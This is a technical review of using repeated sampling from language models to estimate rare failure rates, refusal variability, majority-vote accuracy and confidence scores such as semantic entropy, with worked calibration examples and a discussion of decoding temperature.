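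After 300 draws without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 draws per model typically return no failures. That puts the rate below about 0.15% with the same confidence, but it can't show which of two such models fails less often.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more draws than detecting that failures occur. The relative error of the estimate is about one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That means about 10,000 draws if the failure rate is 1%, and about a million if it is one in 10,000.

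A widely used model can still produce such failures regularly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually have hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions. A failure that occurs on average once in 100,000 queries would have a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but would occur about ten times in a million.

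The draws also have to cover enough different prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 always causes a failure and the rest never do. Drawing 300 answers to a single random prompt has a 1% chance of finding the problem, while drawing one answer to each of 300 random prompts has a 95% chance. Jones and colleagues found that a few queries often account for much of the risk, so repeated draws on a narrow set of prompts can miss most of it.

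### Refusals that change between runs

Refusals vary from run to run too. Larsen gave four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 plainly worded harmful requests, each with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 replies.

The share of requests with mixed labels depends heavily on the number of draws. If a request gets a minority label 5% of the time, five draws have a 23% chance of showing both labels and 20 draws have a 64% chance. Comparisons are therefore fairer when the number of draws is fixed. With five seeds at each temperature, the average share rose from 7.8% under greedy decoding to 19.4% at temperature 1, though some of the 7.8% was judge noise. The share also depends on the label categories. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the 20-draw average from 24.9% to 11.4%.

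Larsen also measured how often one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five. It did so 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three replies at temperature 1 raised the match to 94.8%. These figures are useful for estimating the model's usual behaviour but not for detecting rare failures, since a model that refuses 19 times and complies once still has "refuse" as its majority label.

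Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, drew up to 100 replies from four models to each of about 90 safety prompts. All four had fewer failure-free prompts than in a test with three replies per prompt. Drawing more replies would by itself produce much of that drop, because a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of showing no failures in three replies and a 37% chance in 100. The drop doesn't mean that the smaller test underestimated the average failure rate.

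Temperature made little difference to the failure rate for three of Broadwater's models. For the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the drop may have come more from a reduction in gibberish than from safer answers.

The definition of failure also changed the comparison between models. When only harmful replies counted as failures, Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.4% of the time at temperature 0 and GPT-OSS-20B failed 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Adding replies that should have been refusals raised the ratio to eleven, and adding gibberish as well lowered it to two and a half.

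## Turning repeated answers into a confidence score

Researchers first sampled several answers to the same question to make models more accurate, returning the most common one. The same answers can also measure confidence, on the theory that an answer is more likely to be right when more of them agree on it.

### Majority voting in 2022

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced majority voting under the name self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They gave each model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each question and returned the most common final answer. Voting works when correct solutions reach the same answer and incorrect ones give varied answers. One question asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before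 the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, but two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes.

The sampling was only mildly random. PaLM-540B ran at temperature 0.7 and UL2-20B and LaMDA-137B at 0.5, all with top-k 40, while GPT-3 ran at 0.7 without top-k. Compared with greedy decoding, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a test of common sense. UL2-20B, the smallest model, rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 solutions, which gives most of the gain.

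### What voting adds for reasoning models

Reasoning models get more questions right with a single answer, so voting has fewer errors to remove. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared single solutions from open reasoning models with votes over 512 solutions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew 80 responses to each of 120 competition problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers per question from two small models without long reasoning on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The last column below shows the gain from voting divided by the share of questions that a single answer gets wrong.

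| Model and test | Votes | One answer | Majority vote | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, GSM8K (2022) | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 512 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 512 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 512 | 62.8% | 72.5% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 512 | 68.9% | 72.2% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, four competitions | 80 | 75.6% | 78.3% | 11% |
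| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 27.3% | 31.3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34.2% | 36.9% | 4% |

Voting still helps, but how much varies widely. The two largest reductions come from competitions with only 30 problems each, so they amount to about four problems on HMMT and one or two on AIME. Qwen3-30B-Thinking produced a correct answer at least once for 110 of its 120 problems, but voting selected it for only 94. Voting can also take a lot of computation. Fu, Wang and colleagues report that raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% took 511 extra solutions per problem and 100 million extra tokens.

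*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a vote over eight answers, which needs less compute. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, voting raised accuracy by 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four other models. But the reasoning models started with far fewer errors, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

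When a model's accuracy is already near 100%, each extra point takes many more tokens. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that sampling 15 solutions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6% but used about 15 times as many tokens. A second model chose the most consistent answer instead of taking a plain vote.

In Bahuguna's test, voting raised average accuracy but lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting lowers accuracy on a question when the model's most probable answer is wrong. The averages rose because gains on other questions, a few of them more than 60 points, outweighed these losses.

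Giving more weight to solutions that the model rates as more probable has added little. Wang and colleagues got 74.1% on GSM8K this way, against 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and weighting was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of them. Discarding less confident solutions has had mixed results. When Fu, Wang and colleagues kept only the 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's solutions with the most confident endings, accuracy rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT 2025.

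### From a vote to a vote share

Wang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on GSM8K was higher when more of the solutions agreed with the winning answer. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure, which turns the vote share into a confidence score.

Repeated sampling can produce a good confidence score even when it is a bad way to choose the answer. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, and on each of the other 20 it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Single samples are right on 88 questions on average, while a majority vote over many samples is right on only 80. But the winning answer's vote share is 100% on every question the vote gets right and about 60% on every question it gets wrong, so rejecting answers with a vote share below 80% would catch all the errors.

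Answers with a vote share of 0.7 may be correct more or less than 70% of the time, and the only way to find out is to check them against known correct answers.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters. It is harder when they are sentences, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a score for this case, semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a *Nature* paper, refined the method and tested it more widely. It has three steps:

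1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that neither could be true while the other was false. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, so "Paris" matches "The capital of France is Paris". It compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.
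3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. One way to estimate it is to add up the model's probabilities for the texts in the group, then rescale so that the groups' probabilities sum to 1. A simpler way is to use the fraction of sampled answers that fall in the group. Entropy computed from these fractions is called discrete semantic entropy. It also works with services that don't provide token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the first method.

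Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, because one-way entailment would group a precise answer with a vaguer one. "It opened in October 1998" entails "It opened in 1998", but the second doesn't entail the first, so these answers go into different groups.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The vote share is 0.7, and the entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80$$

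The entropy is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all mean different things.

Suppose the model words all ten answers differently, but seven have one meaning and three have another. The semantic entropy is 0.61. Entropy computed over wordings would be 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers, even though they have only two meanings.

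Entropy depends on how the answers outside the largest group are split, while the vote share does not. Ten answers in groups of 7 and 3 have an entropy of 0.61, and ten in groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have 0.94, though the vote share is 0.7 in both cases. But entropy describes the whole set of answers and doesn't identify the best one. Farquhar and colleagues judged correctness on a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1. If that answer belonged to the group of 3, the entropy would still be 0.61, even though most of the samples disagreed with it.

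Small samples also tend to make the entropy estimate too low. If a model gives two answers equally often, the true entropy is 0.69, but the discrete version with ten samples gives 0.64 on average.

Both studies used ten answers per question. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at temperature 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 and top-k 50, and did not find the method very sensitive to such details. But the settings change how much the answers vary, so an entropy of 0.6 need not indicate the same confidence under both.

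A long text contains many claims, and two versions may agree on only some of them. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each text into single claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. They scored each claim by calculating the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaging over the questions.

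### Measuring whether a score works

Three measures are common, and a small invented test shows how they differ. A user asks ten questions and uses each winning answer's vote share as its confidence score. Five answers have a vote share of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a vote share of 0.6, and two of those are right.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The user sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

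$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. In the example, the ECE is half of |0.8 − 0.9| plus half of |0.4 − 0.6|, which is 0.15. An ECE of zero is perfect. The result depends on the choice of bins, and bins with few answers exaggerate the error. If only ten answers have a confidence of 0.8, the gap between confidence and accuracy will average about 0.10 by chance, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated.

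**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

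Another version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so its maximum is 2. If the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the leading answer is right, this version gives 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14, while the version above gives 0.09. With only two possible answers, it gives exactly double the score of the version above. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same version. Here, "Brier score" means the version with a maximum of 1.

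**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores average 0.5.

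The table compares the vote shares with two other ways of scoring the same ten answers.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Corrected to 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Correcting the scores removes the calibration error but doesn't change how they rank the answers. A real user would have to work out the correction on one set of questions and test it on another. A low ECE isn't enough to show that a score is useful, because giving every answer a score of 0.6, the overall accuracy, also produces an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

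A confidence score can also become poorly calibrated while still ranking answers well. Althoubi combined six signals into a score, fitted it on one family of models, and applied it to others. In five of six transfers, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86. But on the Olmo-3 models, a score fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3.

ECE and the Brier score require a confidence between 0 and 1, so they don't apply directly to semantic entropy. AUROC requires only a ranking, so answers can be ranked from lowest entropy (most confident) to highest. This is one reason most studies of semantic entropy report AUROC.

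On multiple-choice questions, even an excellent confidence score may have an AUROC well below 1, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi found that Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions right, where random guessing would get 25%. If the model answered some questions reliably and guessed at random on the rest, it answered about 18% reliably and got about another 20% right by luck. A confidence score could not separate those lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, which would limit its AUROC to about 0.735. The model's agreement score had an AUROC of 0.605, which is weak even against that limit, but less so than against a limit of 1.

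### How well the scores rank answers

Vote share ranks answers fairly well for some recent open models. Althoubi measured agreement among eight answers from two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off. The AUROC was between 0.918 and 0.956 on MATH-500, and between 0.805 and 0.893 on the other four benchmarks together.

Kuhn and colleagues reported that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA with a 30-billion-parameter model. Counting the groups of answers with the same meaning gave 0.79, so much of the signal came from how many different answers the model gave. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, semantic entropy scored 0.77 and counting groups scored 0.66.

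Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models date from 2023, so the advantage may be different now.

Later criticism has focused on the grouping step. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two errors. Splitting answers that mean the same thing makes the model look less sure than it is, and merging different answers makes it look more sure. If all ten answers agree but the software puts one in its own group, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. If the software merges a group of seven answers with a different group of three, the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.

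Both errors occur in practice. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. Semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable because the dates were put in different groups. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment model had merged, in which 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. It also found that, on three models, semantic entropy was no better with ten answers than with five.

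*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that strict groups miss finer differences in meaning. Under strict grouping, the two dates above count as no more alike than 1998 and 2003. Kernel language entropy uses degrees of similarity instead. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains that kernel language entropy gives the same result as semantic entropy when answers are either equivalent or unrelated.

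Entailment is also the wrong test for some outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) scored function calls, which are instructions a model writes to run other software. With Qwen2.5-7B, grouping the calls by entailment gave an AUROC of 0.60, while grouping only identical text gave 0.75. Two calls are equivalent if they run the same function with equivalent inputs, which a model trained to compare sentences may not detect.

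### The assumption behind agreement scores

Vote share and semantic entropy both rely on a model's answers varying more when it is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues found this pattern on TriviaQA, where ten answers contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

How useful agreement is as a sign of correctness depends on how much more common it is on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose a model answers each question ten times, and at least nine of the answers agree for 70% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. If the model is right on 80% of all questions, an answer with that much agreement is right 93% of the time. If the model is right on only 40%, this drops to 70%. If strong agreement were equally common on right and wrong answers, it wouldn't help a user tell them apart, however many samples the user drew.

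Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. Repeated sampling can expose such errors, but not a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and reported an AUROC of only 0.58.

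## Which decoding rule to use when sampling for confidence

Sampling can give the same model a confidence score of 60% or 99% for the same answer, depending on the temperature. The decoding rule therefore needs to let uncertain answers vary without adding so much noise that confident ones vary too.

### A higher vote share without more knowledge

Suppose a model answers hard and easy questions with a single token. On hard questions, it gives its top answer a probability of 0.60 and two other answers 0.25 and 0.15. On easy questions, it gives its top answer 0.90 and one other answer 0.10. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, so its top answer is right on 60% of the hard questions and 90% of the easy ones. The table shows the top answer's expected vote share and the chance that ten samples all agree on it.

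| Rule | Vote share, hard | Vote share, easy | Ten of ten, hard | Ten of ten, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60% | 90% | 0.6% | 35% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 71% | 90% | 3% | 35% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 70% | 96% | 3% | 65% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81% | 99% | 12% | 88% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 99% | over 99.9% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top answer, and therefore its accuracy, is the same in every row, and only the vote share changes. At temperature 0.2, ten samples usually agree on both easy and hard questions, so the score is too high and doesn't separate the two. Top-k with k = 2 removes an option from the hard questions and nothing from the easy ones, which narrows the gap between their scores.

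*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured this effect on a real model. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2 cut agreement between answers from 66% to 30% and increased the average number of different answers per question from 1.86 to 3.50. Accuracy stayed within about a point of 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6, above which the model began to produce malformed outputs and accuracy fell to 33%. A user who read agreement as the chance of being right would have been far too confident at temperature 0.2.

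### Choosing the temperature

*Generating with Confidence* (2023), an early paper on confidence scores for models that return only text, predicts that sampling-based scores will not work at all at very low temperatures. Most of its tests used temperature 1, and uncertainty was harder to estimate at 0.5.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) studied classifiers that reason before they give a label. By the end of its reasoning, such a model puts nearly all the probability on one label, so the label's token probability is almost always close to 0 or 1. Averaging over several chains of reasoning moved some of these extreme scores towards the middle. A moderate temperature, between 0.7 and 1, worked best.

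The evidence from *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) is less clear. The paper tested whether a solution is more likely to be right when the entropy of sampled answers keeps falling as the reasoning proceeds. It warns that a low temperature understates uncertainty and a high one adds unrelated noise. But the accuracy gap between solutions with and without this pattern was 23.1 points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1. With 300 problems, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so these results don't show which temperature is best.

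Users who have a set of questions with known answers can use it to fit the temperature. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues did this for three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026). They searched for the single temperature that best matched the model's token probabilities to the correct answers, then sampled ten answers to each new question at that temperature. The table gives the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B.

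| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD (answers are in a passage) | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

Temperature 1 came last on all three, although it samples from the model's own distribution. In the invented example, lowering the temperature could only hurt because all the variation reflected real uncertainty. Real samples at temperature 1 also include stray, improbable answers, and a lower temperature probably helps by removing some of them.

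Fitting differs from lowering the temperature because it uses new information, namely the correct answers. Fitting a single number also usually worked better than more flexible corrections, including one that sets a separate temperature for every token. Drawing more than five answers barely changed the ranking, but calibration kept improving up to about ten answers.

Lamb and colleagues also compared two ways to choose the final answer. With the fitted temperature, taking the answer from the largest group of samples gave an AUROC of 0.780 on SQuAD, compared with 0.707 for taking it from a separate greedy run. The difference was much smaller on TriviaQA (0.853 compared with 0.849). All of these tests used short answers.

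This fitting method requires the model's token probabilities. Users who can see only the model's text output can instead try a few temperatures on labelled questions, choose the one with the best score, and check it on other questions.

Without labelled questions, one option is to sample at several temperatures. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) drew five answers to each question, one each at temperatures 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1. They had found that the best single temperature varied by model and dataset. Semantic entropy worked best at 0.6 for Falcon-40B on TriviaQA, at 0.3 for the same model on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, and at 1 for Falcon-7B on TriviaQA.

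Across four models and four sets of questions, the mixture's AUROC was on average 3.77% lower than that of the best temperature for each combination. The AUROC was 5.34% lower with a single temperature chosen for its average score on other combinations, and 5.85% lower with a random temperature. Since most of the AUROCs were around 0.7, the mixture's advantage over the single temperature was only about 0.01.

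Cecere and colleagues found no significant difference between the mixture and the best temperature, but this doesn't show that the two are statistically equal, as they claim. With Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, discrete semantic entropy scored 0.753 with the mixture and 0.814 at the best temperature. The comparison also favored the best temperature, because they picked it using the test questions. They did not test models above 40 billion parameters or vary top-k or top-p.

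A mixture is better for ranking answers than for estimating a probability. On the hard questions in the invented example, the top answer's expected vote share under the mixture would be 79%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time.

### Whether to truncate

Truncation distorts the vote share, so it is worth using only if it brings some other benefit. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared six truncation settings with plain temperature sampling. On models that kept their accuracy as the temperature rose, no truncation method beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1 on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. On models whose accuracy collapsed at high temperatures, every truncation method helped at temperature 1.3.

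*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that majority voting over more samples generally worked best with less truncation. A stray answer can decide a vote among three samples but will usually be outvoted among forty.

For a confidence score, it therefore makes sense to turn truncation off if the model stays coherent without it. If the model produces gibberish, a lower temperature or light truncation may be worth the distortion. (The next section returns to nucleus sampling, in a study of models whose answers have become too alike.)

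### Rewording the question

Repeating a question under greedy (top-1) decoding gives no new information, apart from the rounding effects described earlier. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, instead have the model answer ten reworded versions of the question, each with greedy decoding. They take the most common answer as the final one and use its share of the ten answers as the confidence score.

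They tried four kinds of rewording:

- **Reword** replaces words with synonyms, such as "gastrointestinal tract" for "digestive system".
- **Rephrase** also changes the structure of the sentence.
- **Paraphrase** rebuilds the question more freely.
- **Expansion** makes it longer by adding context.

A separate copy of the same model wrote the new versions. It saw only the question, and the answer options stayed the same.

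**Why counting rewordings could work.** Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and let m be the logit of A minus the logit of B, averaged over wordings. The softmax function gives A the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Each rewording shifts the difference by a random amount ε, and greedy decoding picks A whenever m + ε is above zero. The first proposition assumes that ε follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1. This is a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, and its cumulative probability has the same formula as the softmax for two answers. Therefore

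$$P(m+\varepsilon>0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}=p$$

If the model's probability for A is 0.9, greedy decoding will pick A on 90% of rewordings, so a user can estimate that probability by counting answers even if the provider doesn't reveal it. Yang and colleagues proved this for questions with two possible answers. They checked the noise only for Mistral-7B with expanded questions, where it was approximately logistic.

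The second proposition adds the randomness of top-k sampling. It treats this as another source of logistic noise, with scale s_topk, alongside noise of scale s_rephrase from rewording. The share of answers that are A is then approximately

$$0.5+\frac{p-0.5}{\sqrt{s_{topk}^2+s_{rephrase}^2}}$$

With p = 0.9 and both scales equal to 1, this gives 0.5 + 0.4/1.41, or 0.78. Two sources of noise therefore bring the vote share closer to one half than one source does.

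The formula approximates a curve with a straight line. Without that approximation, the answer in this example is 0.83. The approximation fails badly when the noise is small. For example, a combined scale of 0.5 would give a share of 1.3, but a share can't exceed 1.

The theory also shows that rewording is similar to raising the temperature. For two one-token answers, sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding logistic noise of scale T to m and then choosing greedily. If rewording adds noise of scale 1 to samples drawn at temperature 1, the result is close to sampling at temperature 1.41. Yang and colleagues therefore expect top-k sampling alone, at a well-chosen temperature, to match the best results from rewording.

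A user can't easily tell how much noise the rewordings add. If the model's probability for A is 0.9, greedy decoding would pick A on 99% of rewordings with a noise scale of 0.5, and on 75% with a scale of 2. Even at the ideal scale of 1, the share of rewordings that give A only matches the model's own probability, which may be badly calibrated.

Even when repeated samples agree, rewording the question can reveal that the answer depends on phrasing that shouldn't matter. For example, a model might give A a probability of 0.99 on the original wording but pick B on four of ten rewordings. Repeated samples of the original question would nearly all be A, so sampling alone would not reveal this dependence.

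Yang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. Their baseline gave every greedy answer a confidence of 100%, so its AUROC had to be 0.5. For Llama-2-13B on ARC-Challenge, rewording the questions by expansion cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.154 and raised the AUROC to 0.784. But accuracy fell from 50.8% to 44.1%, and for Mistral-7B on the same questions it fell from 74.2% to 60.2%. They suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question.

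The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration. The version used here has a maximum of 2, and lower is better. The table shows scores for greedy decoding and top-40 sampling, each with and without rewording. The scores with rewording are for the best of the four kinds in each case.

| Questions and model | Greedy, one answer | Greedy, best rewording | Top-40, no rewording | Top-40, best rewording |
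|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.511 | **0.485** |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-7B | 1.034 | 0.778 | **0.761** | 0.828 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-13B | 0.983 | 0.714 | **0.679** | 0.725 |
| ARC-Easy, Mistral-7B | 0.269 | 0.297 | **0.255** | 0.274 |
| ARC-Easy, Llama-2-7B | 0.656 | 0.603 | 0.612 | **0.584** |
| ARC-Easy, Llama-2-13B | 0.767 | 0.552 | **0.528** | 0.643 |
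| OpenBookQA, Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 0.592 | 0.636 | **0.542** |
| OpenBookQA, Llama-2-7B | 1.045 | **0.775** | 0.776 | 0.783 |
| OpenBookQA, Llama-2-13B | 1.165 | 0.729 | **0.708** | 0.763 |

Top-40 sampling has the lowest (best) score in eight of the nine rows of Yang and colleagues' results, and misses the best score in the ninth by 0.001. This is evidence against their conclusion that greedy decoding with rewording often gives the best trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Five of top-40 sampling's eight best scores came without any rewording, although the comparison favours rewording by showing the best of four attempts in each rewording column.

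Greedy decoding with expanded questions ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than plain top-40 sampling in eight of the nine cases. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, for example, the AUROC was 0.847 against 0.600. Part of that advantage may be artificial, because bad rewordings can create errors that are easy to detect. When a rewording destroys the question's meaning, the answers scatter and the most common one is often wrong.

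A user who can sample should therefore start with the original question and add rewordings only if they help on labelled examples. To avoid the loss of accuracy, the user could keep the answer to the original question and use the rewordings only to score it, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Results on later models are mixed. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, on three sets of yes-or-no classification questions. Each model answered ten paraphrases at temperature 0 and gave a confidence for each. A formula fitted on labelled examples, rather than a simple vote, then combined the ten confidence scores.

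Sun and colleagues measured how well the combined score separated the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The combined score from ten paraphrases did better than the confidence from a single question in 9 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, worse in 13 and the same in 3. For Llama-3.1-8B, separation rose from 0.799 to 0.952 on one dataset and fell from 0.943 to 0.790 on another. They conclude that combining several queries helps weak models but can harm strong ones.

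In their study, a single stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values, so a user could set only a few cutoffs. A majority vote over ten yes-or-no answers has the same problem, because its vote share can take only six values, from 50% to 100%.

Another method averages probabilities instead of counting answers. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, describes Prompt Ensembles, which Zollo and Zemel formalised in 2025. The model answers the original question and several rewordings with greedy decoding, and the score is the average probability of the answers, adjusted for length. As described, the score doesn't depend on whether the answers match, so five different answers, each with a probability of 0.95, would still score 0.95.

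### Beam search for short answers

Repeated samples of a short answer are often identical. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) drew ten samples from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. When the greedy answer was two to four tokens long, about 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. When it was eight or more tokens long, about 17% did.

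When a user sees only text, duplicate samples are useful because their frequency estimates the text's probability. But if the software already reports that probability, a duplicate adds no information and uses a draw that could have produced a different answer.

Beam search is designed to find different texts. With a width of ten, it extends each of the ten most probable partial texts with possible next tokens, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats until the texts are complete. In the earlier X/Y example, beam search with a width of two keeps both X and Y after the first step. After the second, it keeps Y followed by B (0.405) and X followed by A (0.22). Greedy decoding missed Y followed by B because it dropped Y at the first step.

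The ten texts, or beams, are not random draws, so counting them equally would give unlikely answers too much influence. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each beam b_i by its share of the total probability:

$$w_i=\frac{p(b_i)}{\sum_j p(b_j)}$$

In the X/Y example, this gives B a weight of 0.405/0.625, or 65%, compared with its true probability of 60%. Answer C gets no weight, although its true probability is 18%.

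Beams can also have the same meaning but different wording. When asked for the number of Beethoven's "Pastoral" symphony, Gemma gave "sixth" a probability of 0.314, "6" 0.169 and "6th" 0.104. The method therefore uses a second model to rate how similar each beam is to the answer given, from 0 to 1. The uncertainty score is the weighted average of one minus that similarity.

**When beams beat samples.** Random samples give the right score on average, but each set of ten has some random error. Beams have no random error, but they leave out every text beyond the top ten. Let m_B be the total probability of the beams, and let d be the gap between the average dissimilarity of the missing texts and that of the beams. The error from leaving texts out is then (1 − m_B)d. The typical error from M random samples is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity over all the model's texts.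 The beams have the smaller expected squared error when

$$(1-m_B)\,d<\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt M}$$

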